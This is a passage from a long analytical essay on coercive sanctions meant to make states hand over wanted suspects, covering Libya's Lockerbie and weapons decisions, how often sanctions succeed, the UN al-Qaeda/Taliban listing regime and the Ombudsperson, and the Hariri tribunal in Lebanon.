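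Even in the Balkans, the EU's influence is temporary. Batt and colleagues observe that the EU finds it much harder to put this kind of pressure on members than on candidates. The EU may also want a candidate for other reasons. Walsch (2025) argues that since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU has still spoken of strict conditions in the Western Balkans but applied them more flexibly, because it wants to keep the region on its side.

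## The dispute over why Libya gave way and how often sanctions work, 2001–2016

Libya surrendered the two Lockerbie suspects in April 1999, although it had no prospect of joining the European Union. In December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, it also agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Politicians and scholars have argued ever since about whether sanctions, diplomacy or fear changed Qaddafi's mind.

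Many of them treat the two decisions as one, but Libya's situation was quite different each time.

| | Surrender of the suspects, April 1999 | Weapons decision, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | In force until the men reached the Netherlands | Lifted three months earlier |
| US sanctions | In force | In force |
| Libya's oil revenue | Under $6 billion in 1998 | Almost $12 billion a year on average from 2000 to 2003 |
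| Risk of invasion | No sign of one | American troops had just overthrown another Arab ruler |
| Main reward | Suspension of UN sanctions | Normal relations with the United States and an end to its sanctions |

### Economic pressure and the Libyan pragmatists

Much of the evidence that sanctions hurt Libya comes from Meghan O'Sullivan's book *Shrewd Sanctions* (2003). As Nephew summarises her findings, American sanctions did little damage on their own before 1992, except at oilfields that American companies had run. Libya lost those companies' expertise and spare parts, and European governments agreed that their companies would not take over the fields. But rising production elsewhere in Libya made up for the loss.

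UN sanctions made it harder to buy replacements from other countries. In a 1999 interview quoted by Jentleson and Whytock, the head of Libya's National Oil Corporation said his staff had searched junkyards for old parts to recondition and had tried, without success, to make their own. Hurd cites trade figures showing Libya's exports fell 11 percent in 1992 and 24 percent in 1993. Oil sales were still legal, so lower oil prices may account for some of the decline.

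Libya's need for American technology also helps explain its 2003 decision. By then it could trade freely with Europe and its oil revenue had roughly doubled, so it was no longer in an economic crisis. But its oilfields still relied on American equipment, and it expected higher bids for new concessions if American companies could compete. Staying under American sanctions meant losing a good deal of future income.

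An explanation based on economic losses still has to show how they influenced Qaddafi's decision. In the mid-1990s senior officials disagreed about how to respond to the losses. Pragmatists such as the energy minister, Abdallah Salim al-Badri, wanted economic reform and foreign investment, while Abdelssalem Jalloud, an old confidant of Qaddafi, wanted to keep defying the West. Qaddafi took no side until 1998, when he announced that "the fashion now is the free market and investments".

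The political scientist Dirk Vandewalle gives these officials much of the credit. In *The Origins and Parameters of Libya's Recent Actions*, he argues that the new technocrats' pragmatism, the toll of sanctions and the need for oil investment slowly moved Libya to meet Western demands. In Jentleson and Whytock's terms, the pragmatists were "transmission belts".

Qaddafi also had urgent reasons to want more money. *Libya after Lockerbie* (Takeyh 2001) links the wage freezes of the 1990s to an Islamist insurgency. Attacks on the government killed an estimated 600 people between 1995 and 1998, and in May 1998 Qaddafi sent about 1,000 troops into Benghazi to break the insurgents' hold on the city. That year Libya also obtained the first Interpol warrant for Osama bin Laden, so it shared an enemy with Washington.

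It is less clear that the pragmatists had won. Four months after the handover, Takeyh (1999) argued in *Qadhafi's Calculated Diplomacy* that Qaddafi had changed his tactics but not his philosophy. He said Qaddafi had abandoned economic liberalisation and was offering contracts and aid abroad to discourage other governments from reimposing the sanctions. Takeyh later thought the change went deeper, but a 2010 study for the Washington Institute still found hardliners in the regime who opposed reform.

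The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Qaddafi sided with the pragmatists the same year Britain and the United States offered a trial in the Netherlands. The offer may have strengthened the pragmatists by showing that compromise could bring relief.

### Fear of attack

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney attributed Libya's decision on weapons to the use of force elsewhere. Cheney called the decision one of the great by-products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and stressed that it came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Bush said in his 2004 State of the Union address that nine months of talks with Libya had succeeded because nobody could now doubt America's word.

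The invasion of Iraq cannot explain why Libya surrendered the suspects four years earlier, but it could explain Libya's later decision to disarm. The best evidence is that Libya went on buying nuclear technology after handing them over, which suggests it had not yet decided to give up its weapons program. It acquired two advanced centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more. In late 2001 or early 2002 it obtained a design for a nuclear weapon from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

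Martin Indyk, who led secret American talks with Libya in 1999, disagrees with Bush. In *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand* (2004), he says that Libya offered to surrender its weapons programmes at the first meeting, in May 1999. The Americans put the offer aside because they wanted to settle Lockerbie first and did not consider the weapons an imminent threat.

Indyk's account shows that Libya was willing to discuss its weapons before the Iraq war. But the specific steps he describes concern chemical weapons. Libya would join the treaty that bans them and open facilities to inspection. He says the nuclear programme barely existed at the time. Libya then expanded it, so its 1999 offer may have been much smaller than what it agreed to in 2003.

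Other writers also play down Iraq's role. Leverett (2004), in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*, disputes Bush's account, and MERIP's *Rogue Libya's Long Road* (2007) calls the settlement largely unrelated to events in Iraq. In January 2003, two months before the invasion, the Los Angeles Times article *Sanctions No Longer Serve U.S. Interests* already credited multilateral sanctions with starting Qaddafi on the way to reform.

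Serious talks about weapons seem to have begun in August 2002, when a British minister, Michael O'Brien, raised the subject with Qaddafi and got an encouraging answer. This was before the invasion of Iraq, but American threats against Libya had already begun. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, had publicly accused Libya of seeking weapons of mass destruction. According to Middle East Quarterly, Qaddafi's government wanted guarantees that American gestures were not a trick to destroy it.

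Hurd suggests that the Iraq war could also have mattered by increasing what Libya could get for giving up its weapons programmes, because Bush had made weapons of mass destruction central to his case for war. This could be true whether or not the war frightened Qaddafi. The war also tied down much of the American army, which made an invasion of Libya less likely.

In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya could no longer deny having a serious nuclear programme, and it soon let in American and British experts. Nephew accepts that the seizure and the Iraq war may have finally persuaded Libya to disarm, but notes that it had started looking for a settlement well before either. The war probably affected when Libya disarmed and how completely, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the seizure.

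### The air strikes of April 1986

The United States had used force against Libya before. On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed three people, including two American soldiers. Ten days later American aircraft attacked military sites, alleged terrorist camps and Qaddafi's family compound.

The planners hoped to provoke a coup, but the attack strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals and temporarily made him more popular. George Shultz, then secretary of state, later wrote that Qaddafi quietened down after a flurry of revenge. A 1997 Pentagon report instead described a Libyan campaign of revenge that went on for years. The State Department ranked Libya as the third most active state sponsor of terrorism in both 1987 and 1988, and the Lockerbie bombing came at the end of 1988.

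Nobody knows how many attacks Libya would have sponsored if the United States had not bombed it in 1986, but it is hard to see the raid as a success. Even so, the raid is only weak evidence about why Libya gave way in 2003. Qaddafi had survived a single night of bombing, whereas Saddam Hussein had lost his country. The United States had also offered Libya nothing then for changing its behaviour.

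### Limited aims and three periods of pressure

Jentleson and Whytock think the failure of 1986 and the later successes have a common explanation. They argue that a coercing state needs to meet three conditions:

- **Proportionality:** its demands have to be modest enough for its limited means, which can rarely persuade a ruler to give up power.
- **Reciprocity:** both sides understand which concession earns which reward, and the target does not expect to get the reward without conceding.
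- **Coercive credibility:** the target believes that refusing will have consequences.

These conditions are easier to meet if other powerful governments help and there is little opposition at home. Success also depends on whether the target's economy can absorb the losses and whether its elites block the pressure or pass it on.

They test this by comparing three periods of American policy towards Libya.

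| Period | American aim | Pressure | What Libya could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1988 | Officially new policies; in practice Qaddafi's removal | American sanctions and air strikes, with little European help | Almost nothing | Terrorism and weapons programmes continued |
| 1989–1998 | New policies | UN sanctions and threats against chemical weapons plants | Little until the offer of August 1998 | Less terrorism, but no surrender and a revived nuclear programme |
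| 1999–2003 | New policies | American sanctions, intelligence and a more credible threat of force | Rewards in stages | Lockerbie settlement and the weapons agreement |

In the first period, the revolutionary committees acted as circuit breakers. Qaddafi had organised these groups of zealots to enforce his ideas, and they suppressed opposition at home and supported radical groups abroad. By the 1990s they were making so many enemies that Qaddafi restrained them.

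In the second period, limited threats achieved only partial results. Fearing an attack on its chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya staged a fire in 1990 and claimed that the fire had destroyed the plant. Production there did stop. In 1996 the US defence secretary, William Perry, said that the United States would not let Libya begin production at another plant, in Tarhuna. Libya halted construction but kept its chemical weapons programme.

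In the third period Libya could see what it would gain from each step. Britain restored relations once Libya accepted general responsibility for the death of Yvonne Fletcher, a police officer shot from the Libyan mission in London in 1984. Indyk told the Libyans that settling Lockerbie could end the UN sanctions, but that American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with the weapons. In 2001 American and British officials gave the Libyans what Leverett called a "script" of what to do and say about compensation and responsibility.

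Libya also kept asking for assurances that the United States would not use its concessions to bring down the regime. Jentleson and Whytock consider these assurances crucial. Some officials in the Bush administration wanted Qaddafi gone, and Britain persuaded the White House to keep Bolton off the negotiating team.

Comparing Libya with itself in different periods has an advantage, because Qaddafi ruled throughout. But much else changed between the periods, as the Soviet Union collapsed, oil prices moved sharply and the Islamist insurgency began. It is also easier to call a strategy balanced once you know that it worked.

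Their dividing line is also a problem because the Anglo-American offer that broke the deadlock came in August 1998, near the end of a period they describe as lacking reciprocity. Their argument looks stronger if the third period begins with that offer. The sanctions had not become harsher by then and the coalition was weakening, so the main change in Libya's favour was in the terms.

Libya's later history complicates the advice they draw from the case. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Another ruler might now place less value on a promise to leave him in power, though the overthrow does not change Qaddafi's reasons for disarming in 2003.

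### Why Washington and London improved the terms

Economic pressure can explain why Libya wanted a settlement, but not why Britain and the United States accepted in 1998 a plan they had rejected in 1994. Hurd argues that they accepted the plan because the sanctions had lost legitimacy, which put the Security Council's authority at risk.

Part of his evidence is that African states publicised the flights they made in breach of the flight ban, which suggests they thought they could justify them. But a government that merely expected no punishment might have done the same.

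The sanctions can be said to have worked, since Libya delivered the men, paid compensation and reduced its terrorism. Hurd replies that Libya also gained several years' delay, assurances about the investigation and greater prestige in Africa by holding out. The delay was expensive for Libya too, so its net gain is hard to judge.

Hurd's explanation is compatible with O'Sullivan's evidence, because sanctions can hurt the target even while they are hard to sustain. If the sanctions had collapsed completely, Qaddafi would have had little reason to send the suspects to the Netherlands. Britain and the United States made their offer while there were still sanctions to suspend.

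### How often sanctions work

Researchers have also tried to count how often sanctions succeed. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 115 cases since 1914 and judged 40 of them, about a third, successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the coercing state got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

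Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 cases, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, judged that six were not really economic sanctions, and considered three unclear. This reduced the success rate from about 35 percent to 4 percent.

The two counts differ mostly because they measure different things. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had contributed to a fairly good result, even alongside other pressure. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace force, so he counted a success only if the target conceded much of what was demanded and no other explanation was more convincing. Libya's 1999 surrender would probably pass his test, since nobody was threatening to invade. The 2003 decision might well fail it, because the invasion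 of Iraq could be a more convincing explanation.

| Study | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 | 115 cases of economic sanctions | About 35 percent |
| Pape, 1997 | The same 115 | 4 percent |
| Art and Cronin, 2003 | American coercive diplomacy, including threats and limited force | 32 percent |
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007 | 204 episodes of economic sanctions | 34 percent |
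| Targeted Sanctions Consortium, 2016 | 63 episodes of UN targeted sanctions | 10 percent for coercing; just over 25 percent each for constraining and signalling |

In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy succeeded about half the time, while those aimed at changing a government succeeded only about 30 percent of the time. This fits Jentleson and Whytock's emphasis on limited aims. But even a demand for two suspects may not seem modest to a ruler who fears what they will say in court.

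Art and Cronin's 32 percent is based on both their own case studies and earlier ones by Alexander George and William Simons. In every case the United States was the coercing state and was stronger than its target. Six of the cases from the 1990s concern Saddam Hussein's Iraq, so they are hardly independent tests. Jentleson and Whytock also object to counting Haiti in 1994 as a success for coercive diplomacy, saying that the settlement required a full-scale American military deployment.

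The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, studied only UN sanctions aimed at particular people, goods or activities. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho published its results in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016). The group divided each case into episodes, starting a new one when the sanctions or their purpose changed. It judged three aims separately: coercing (getting the target to change its behaviour), constraining (making the behaviour harder or more expensive) and signalling (publicly condemning the behaviour as a breach of international rules).

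That distinction matters when a state shelters suspects, because an arms embargo may weaken a state that never surrenders anyone. The 10 percent figure is the most relevant to a government choosing sanctions to get a suspect into court, though few of the 63 episodes involved such a demand.

### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

Counts of imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave way to a threat. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that this makes economic pressure look weaker than it is, because the targets most willing to concede do so before any sanctions start, leaving the stubborn ones to be counted.

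Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. Forty targets concede at once. The government imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those then concede. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 percent, although the government got its way in 55 of the 100 disputes.

Missing cases can also hide failures. Suppose instead that only five targets concede to the threat, the government quietly drops another 35 threats, and it again imposes sanctions on 60 targets and succeeds with 15. The researcher still finds a success rate of 25 percent, but the true rate, including threats, is 20 percent. Nobody can correct the bias without knowing how many threats governments made and abandoned, and many of those threats were private.

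A later dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi (2014) covers about 1,400 episodes of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Including threats helps, but the dataset still misses those that nobody reported.

The choice of which cases to count matters a great deal when the cases involve sheltered suspects. Syria expelled Öcalan without any sanctions, so a list of sanctions would leave out one of the quickest successes. A count based on the Security Council's formal demands would also miss Sudan's expulsion of bin Laden.

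### What the Libyan case can show

Between 1992 and 2001, the Security Council used sanctions to press three hosts to give up wanted men. Libya complied, while Sudan and the Taliban did not. Three cases are a weak basis for estimating a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 percent to 91 percent.

Still, the case shows that such rulers can give way to sanctions, because Qaddafi sent a senior intelligence officer to a foreign court without an invasion or a threat of one. A neutral venue is not enough by itself, since the Taliban did not give way even though the Council left one open to them from the start.

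Jentleson and Whytock call Libya the strongest success for coercive diplomacy since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which also makes it unusual. They repeat George's warning that analysts must allow for the differences between cases before applying lessons from one to another. In Libya's case, Qaddafi's thinking is the hardest thing to establish. Most of the evidence comes from his speeches, Libyan officials and foreigners who negotiated with him, and nearly all of these people had an interest in how his motives were explained.

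## From sanctioning states to listing individuals, 2001–2026

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban to make their government turn over bin Laden. By the end of 2001 that government had fallen and bin Laden had fled, so the sanctions no longer served their original purpose. Instead of ending them, the Council turned them into a worldwide list of people and organisations, which all UN members must still enforce.

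### Resolution 1390

The Security Council first freed Ariana, the Afghan airline, from the flight ban and the asset freeze because the Taliban no longer owned or ran it. *UN Security Council Lifts Sanctions on Afghanistan's Airline* reproduces that decision, resolution 1388. In January 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1390 at a two-minute meeting. The United Nations' *Security Council Continues Sanctions Against Usama bin Laden, Al-Qaida Organization, Taliban* (2002) contains the text.

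Resolution 1390 ended the ban on Taliban flights. It required every state to freeze the assets of bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and anyone "associated with" them whose name was on a list kept by the Council's sanctions committee. Each state also had to bar them from entering or crossing its territory and stop anyone from supplying them with arms. Naming a person or organisation for measures like these is called listing.

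According to *United Nations Security Council 1267 on Measures Against the Taliban*, the Council stopped calling the Taliban "authorities" after October 2001 and treated them as an armed group. The new travel ban and arms embargo applied worldwide.

In the preamble to resolution 1390, the Council recalled that the Taliban had ignored its demand to hand over bin Laden, but it did not ask anyone to deliver him, which made sense because nobody knew where he was. States still had a general duty under resolution 1373, adopted after the 11 September attacks, to refuse terrorists a safe haven and bring them to justice, but that resolution named no suspects or host states.

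The Taliban could have ended the earlier sanctions by giving up bin Laden. Under resolution 1390, the penalties apply to the listed person, and a host that freezes his money and keeps weapons from him has done most of what the Council requires. The travel ban covers entry and transit, so it does not oblige a host to arrest or expel someone already there. The host's loss from continued pressure, S in the decision rule, is therefore close to zero.

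The travel ban may even help to keep a suspect where he is, because it makes it harder for him to find a new host. That is not necessarily bad, given that bin Laden moved to Afghanistan after Sudan expelled him and organized attacks from there. The ban would not prevent a suspect's surrender, because it exempts travel needed for court proceedings.

### How a name goes on the list and comes off

A listing goes through five steps:

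1. A government proposes a name to the sanctions committee and explains its reasons, some of which may stay secret.
2. The committee, which has the same fifteen members as the Security Council, decides by consensus. The proposal passes if nobody objects within a set period, now ten working days.
3. The committee publishes the name, and every state must freeze the person's assets without delay. No court has to convict or even charge him.
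4. The committee reviews the entries from time to time, partly to find people who have died or whom nobody can identify.
5. The committee can remove a name by consensus. Since 2009 people on the al-Qaeda list have also been able to petition an independent official, the Ombudsperson.

States need domestic law to carry out the third step. The European Union did so for all its members through *Council Regulation (EC) No 881/2002* (2002).

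Wachtel, in *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime*, a policy brief from about 2022, says that in the early years members largely deferred to whichever government proposed a name, usually the United States or Russia. Governments also had different legal standards for the evidence behind a proposal. The Council did not spell out who counted as "associated with" al-Qaeda and the Taliban until 2005, according to UN News' *Sanctions against Al-Qaida, Taliban strengthened by Security Council*. By then the list was approaching 500 names.

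Because decisions required consensus, adding a name was much easier than removing one. A government that wanted to stop a listing had to object to an ally's intelligence, often without having seen it. Once someone was listed, the government that had proposed him could keep him on the list just by continuing to object to his removal.

Some of the countries that suffer most from terrorism rarely propose names for the sanctions list. Wachtel mentions Indonesia, Iraq, the Philippines and Tunisia. Their officials may fear becoming targets themselves, or may regard the list as a Western instrument.

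### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States accused of supporting al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets. Kadi sued in the EU's courts, arguing that nobody had told him the reasons, heard his side or given him an independent review.

The lower court ruled against Kadi in 2005, largely because member states had to obey the Security Council. The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly when it turned down Libya's request in 1992. But in September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned the 2005 ruling. It said it was reviewing the EU's own regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that EU law had to respect basic rights even when it carried out a UN decision. The court annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets but gave the EU three months to correct its procedure. The EU sent him a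 summary of the reasons and froze his assets again.

After the judgment, another defeat might force European governments to disobey either their own courts or the Security Council. According to Wachtel, France and Britain then pressed for fairer procedures at the UN, hoping to settle the courts' objections there. The Council had already created an office in 2006 to receive requests for removal from the list, but that office only passed them on. In 2008 the Council ordered a review of all 488 names then on the list, and the committee removed 45 of them, about 9 percent.

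The Council created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009, in resolution 1904. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the petitioner and reports on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping him on the list. The first, Kimberly Prost, had been a judge at the Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal.

At first Prost could only present the arguments to the committee. The Council strengthened her position in June 2011 with resolution 1989. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members reject the recommendation or one of them refers it to the Council. A single objection is therefore no longer enough to keep someone on the list. A permanent member can still veto the removal in the Council, but according to Wachtel none had done so by March 2022.

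By the early 2020s the Ombudspersons had completed more than 80 cases, and roughly seven in ten had ended in removal. This is far higher than the 9 percent in the committee's own review, but the two figures are not really comparable, because people with a weak case against them are more likely to petition. A removal also does not prove that the original listing was a mistake, because the Ombudsperson looks at current information and some petitioners may have cut their ties since being listed.

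Kadi also petitioned, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012, after eleven years. The European Court of Justice still ruled on his case in July 2013. It found that the EU had not substantiated any of the allegations against him, and it was not satisfied that the Ombudsperson gave listed people effective judicial protection.

The ruling discouraged further reform. Wachtel notes that the Council had not extended the Ombudsperson's mandate to any other sanctions by 2022, so a suspected member of al-Qaeda had a better chance of a fair hearing than someone the Council had sanctioned over Libya or Mali. The United States had worried that a strong appeals process might become a precedent for the sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

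### Splitting the list to bargain with the Taliban

On 17 June 2011, six weeks after American troops killed bin Laden, the Council divided the list in two. Resolution 1989 dealt with al-Qaeda, and resolution 1988 created a separate list and committee for the Taliban. The Council aimed to encourage the Taliban to break with al-Qaeda and make peace with the Afghan government.

Under resolution 1988, Taliban members could expect quicker removal from the sanctions list if they gave up violence, cut their links to international terrorists and respected the Afghan constitution. Levitt (2011) explains in *UN Promotes Splitting the Taliban from al-Qaeda* that the Afghan government's High Peace Council, which was trying to arrange talks, had to recommend each removal. Four of the council's members were still on the list. The Afghan ambassador to the UN called it humiliating that his government could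 not remove people who had joined the peace process.

| | Resolution 1267 (1999) | Resolution 1390 (2002) | Resolution 1988 (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | The Taliban as rulers of Afghanistan | Listed people and groups anywhere | Listed people and groups linked to the Taliban |
| What the Council wanted | The surrender of bin Laden | To deny its targets money, travel and weapons | The same, and a peace settlement |
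| How a target could escape the sanctions | By turning over bin Laden | By getting its name removed | By getting its name removed, more easily after joining the peace process |

In July 2011 the new committee removed from its list 14 former Taliban members who had already changed sides, including the four on the peace council. Commanders who were still fighting had to accept the constitution they were trying to overthrow before they could be removed too, so the offer suited defectors much better than the leadership.

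The Taliban's leaders wanted to get off the list, which gave the United States something to offer in negotiations. In a 2012 report cited by Wachtel, the Monitoring Team, the experts who advise the two committees, wrote that the Taliban resented the stigma and kept asking to be removed as a condition for peace.

The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha on 29 February 2020. The Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. They also agreed not to host such groups and to stop them from recruiting, training and raising money. In return, the United States would withdraw its troops within 14 months and start talks with other Security Council members about taking the Taliban off the UN list, with the aim of finishing by 29 May 2020.

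The agreement did not require the Taliban to hand over anyone. It was also a weak bargain, because the Taliban valued the withdrawal far more than removal from the sanctions list, and the United States withdrew without waiting for a clear break with al-Qaeda. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving. They were never removed from the list, but they needed removal less once they held power.

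### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan since 2021

On 31 July 2022 an American drone strike killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader since bin Laden's death, at a house in central Kabul. American officials said that senior members of the Haqqani network, a powerful faction of the Taliban, had known he was there. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, accused the Taliban of grossly violating the Doha agreement. The Taliban said they had not known al-Zawahiri was in Kabul, and they accused the United States of breaking the agreement with the strike.

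The Taliban still deny that any terrorist groups operate in Afghanistan. The Monitoring Team calls this "not credible" in its sixteenth report on the Taliban, circulated as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025* (2025). It found that the Taliban host and support al-Qaeda, that senior al-Qaeda commanders reportedly live in Kabul, and that some members reportedly work in the government and security forces. In summer 2024 Sayf al-Adl, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, urged followers to go to Afghanistan for training.

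The Monitoring Team also found that the Taliban keep tight control of al-Qaeda and limit its activities abroad because they know the risks. If this is right, the Taliban have kept part of the Doha promise but broken the part about hosting. From the American point of view, this would be an improvement on the 1990s, though the Taliban could stop restraining al-Qaeda.

Later evidence gives much the same picture:

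- The team's February 2026 report, published with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026* (2026), described Afghanistan as a "permissive environment" for several terrorist groups. Radio Azadi's *گروه نظارت بر تحریمهای ملل متحد* adds that the report placed Osama Mahmoud, the leader of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, in Kabul. The United States offers $10 million for information about him.
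- The latest report, dated 10 August 2026, found al-Qaeda's status and strength in Afghanistan unchanged. According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, it also mentioned a new al-Qaeda camp in Nuristan, in the east, and Afghan identity cards for leaders of the South Asian branch.
- In September the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED also concluded that al-Qaeda still operated under the Taliban, as reported by Rahmati (2026), in *25 Years After 9/11, Al-Qaeda Remains Active in Afghanistan*.

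The Monitoring Team's findings warrant some caution. The team depends mainly on what governments tell it, and a shortage of UN money severely limited its travel in 2025, although some members reached Kabul. Pakistan, which was fighting the Taliban along the border that autumn, has an obvious interest in the findings. Experts also disagree about details. In FDD's *UN report* (2026), Edmund Fitton-Brown, a former coordinator of the team, disputes one of its latest claims about al-Qaeda. But a wide range of states have reported al-Qaeda's presence, and al-Zawahiri was in fact in Kabul.

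The Taliban have done slightly more about Tehrik-e Taliban Pakistan (TTP), a militant group that attacks Pakistan from Afghan territory. According to BolNews' *UN Report*, the Taliban moved about 2,000 fighters and their families away from the border, and their leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, reportedly warned the group that it might lose his support. By then Pakistan had bombed Afghanistan and closed border crossings, at an estimated cost to the Afghan economy of $1 million a day. This pressure probably influenced the Taliban more than the UN list did, but TTP's attacks continued and the Taliban surrendered nobody.

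The Taliban have gained some of the diplomatic acceptance they want without handing over the wanted people they shelter. In July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognise their government since they returned to power. By late 2025, 28 foreign missions and international organisations were present in Kabul. This makes recognition less useful as a reward for surrendering anyone.

### Whether listing reduces terrorist financing

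Levitt called the sanctions one of the most effective tools for limiting fundraising and recruitment by al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but gave no figures. Wachtel is much more doubtful, and complains that in twenty years the Security Council never seriously checked whether listing worked.

The amounts frozen seem to be small. People whose assets are frozen can ask for exemptions to pay for things like food and rent, but the committee received only about four such requests a year between 2011 and 2021. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that governments had frozen few funds after the first few months, and Wachtel thinks even then the American government's own freezes probably did more than the UN's.

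A small total of frozen assets is weak evidence of whether listing works, because there would be little to freeze whether donors had stopped sending money through banks or the money had moved by other routes. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the groups can still afford, and the evidence on that is discouraging. According to BolNews, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, south of the Sahara, collected a ransom of about $50 million in 2025 and used it to help pay for an offensive in Mali. Islamic State's Afghan branch takes donations in cryptocurrency and kidnaps local businessmen. Asset freezes do little to stop income like this, though they may still deter wealthy donors who keep their money in banks.

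Many states also lack the laws or staff to carry out a freeze, and some lack the will. Wachtel thinks they respond better to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list". Banks often avoid those countries, which again puts pressure on states, but to improve their controls rather than to hand over a suspect.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that UN sanctions constrain their targets more often than they coerce them. This is a reasonable argument for listing people whom nobody expects to capture, but not for using a list to get them into court.

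The Taliban list now seems to be mostly a signal. In 2012 fewer than 7 percent of Afghans had a bank account, so the asset freeze could block little. The list names 135 people and five organisations. At least 58 of the people are now in the government, but Akhundzada, who rules the country, is not listed. In the eighteen months to November 2025 the committee approved 38 requests for exemptions from the travel ban, more than half of them for international meetings. States often asked only after the trip had begun or ended.

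But the Taliban still want recognition, and their listing reminds other governments why most of them withhold it. In February 2026 the Council voted unanimously to keep the sanctions in force (United Nations, 2026). Russia voted in favour, although seven months earlier it had recognised the Taliban government, whose ministers are among those sanctioned.

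## States that cannot hand over the people they host, 2001–2026

Pressure can persuade a government to hand over a suspect, but it cannot give the government the means to arrest him.

The decision rule assumes that a host can deliver a suspect once it decides to. Dropping that assumption takes two more terms: c, the chance that an attempt to seize him succeeds, and A, what the attempt costs in fighting whether or not it succeeds. If the pressure continues after a failed attempt, the host tries only if

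c(qS + rB − V − L) > A

In the earlier example, the host surrendered its suspect because qS + rB = 9 exceeded V + L = 7. If its forces have a 30 percent chance of catching him (c = 0.3) and the attempt costs 3 (A = 3), the left side is 0.3 × (9 − 7) = 0.6, so the host does not try. Doubling S from 10 to 20 raises the left side only to 2.4, which is still less than 3. But if training and equipment raise c to 0.7 and lower A to 1, the left side is 1.4 and the host tries without extra pressure.

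Outsiders could also promise to ease the pressure if the host makes an honest attempt and fails. In this example, the host would then try even with its existing forces. But it could get the same relief by raiding a house it knows is empty, so the promise is useful only if outsiders can tell a real attempt from a fake one.

### Telling inability from pretence

A host that cannot find a suspect looks much like one that is hiding him. A state loses little by claiming it cannot hand someone over, and the claim attracts less blame than a refusal and may bring in foreign aid. Sudan said in 1996 that it could not find the men wanted for the attack on Mubarak, and nobody tested the claim.

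Even a host state's own investigators may not know whether its officials helped a wanted person hide. Osama bin Laden lived for years in Abbottabad, close to Pakistan's military academy. American officials did not warn Pakistan before the 2011 raid because they feared that someone would tip him off. A Pakistani commission of inquiry later blamed gross incompetence, but could not rule out that some officials had helped him.

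A government that cannot storm a militia's stronghold can still give investigators documents, pay its share of a court's costs and dismiss officials who protect the suspect. Whether it does these things is only a partial test of its willingness to cooperate, because a government can do all of them to avoid having to do more.

### The Hariri suspects in Lebanon

On 14 February 2005 a truck bomb in Beirut killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 other people. The Lebanese government agreed with the UN to set up a special tribunal, but the speaker of parliament refused to call a vote on it. In 2007 the Security Council brought the agreement into force itself through resolution 1757, adopted under Chapter VII.

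In June 2011 the tribunal indicted four members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Shia party and militia, and it later added a fifth. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said nobody would arrest them even in 300 years. That August *Time* magazine published an interview with a man it described as one of the four. He said the authorities knew where he lived but could not arrest him. Hezbollah said the interview was fabricated.

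The Lebanese government had good reason to fear a confrontation with Hezbollah. In May 2008 the cabinet tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network. Hezbollah's fighters took over much of west Beirut within days, and the cabinet backed down. Trying to arrest the suspects might have started a civil war, so A was enormous.

But the government was also divided about whether it wanted them arrested. In January 2011 Hezbollah and its allies had brought down the government of Hariri's son, Saad, over the tribunal, and the next cabinet included Hezbollah ministers. Its prime minister, Najib Mikati, still paid Lebanon's share of the tribunal's costs that November, over Hezbollah's objections, which suggests he was willing to cooperate as long as it did not require force.

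The Security Council did not impose sanctions on Lebanon for failing to make the arrests. Sanctions would have weakened the government and army much more than Hezbollah, which had its own income from Iran.

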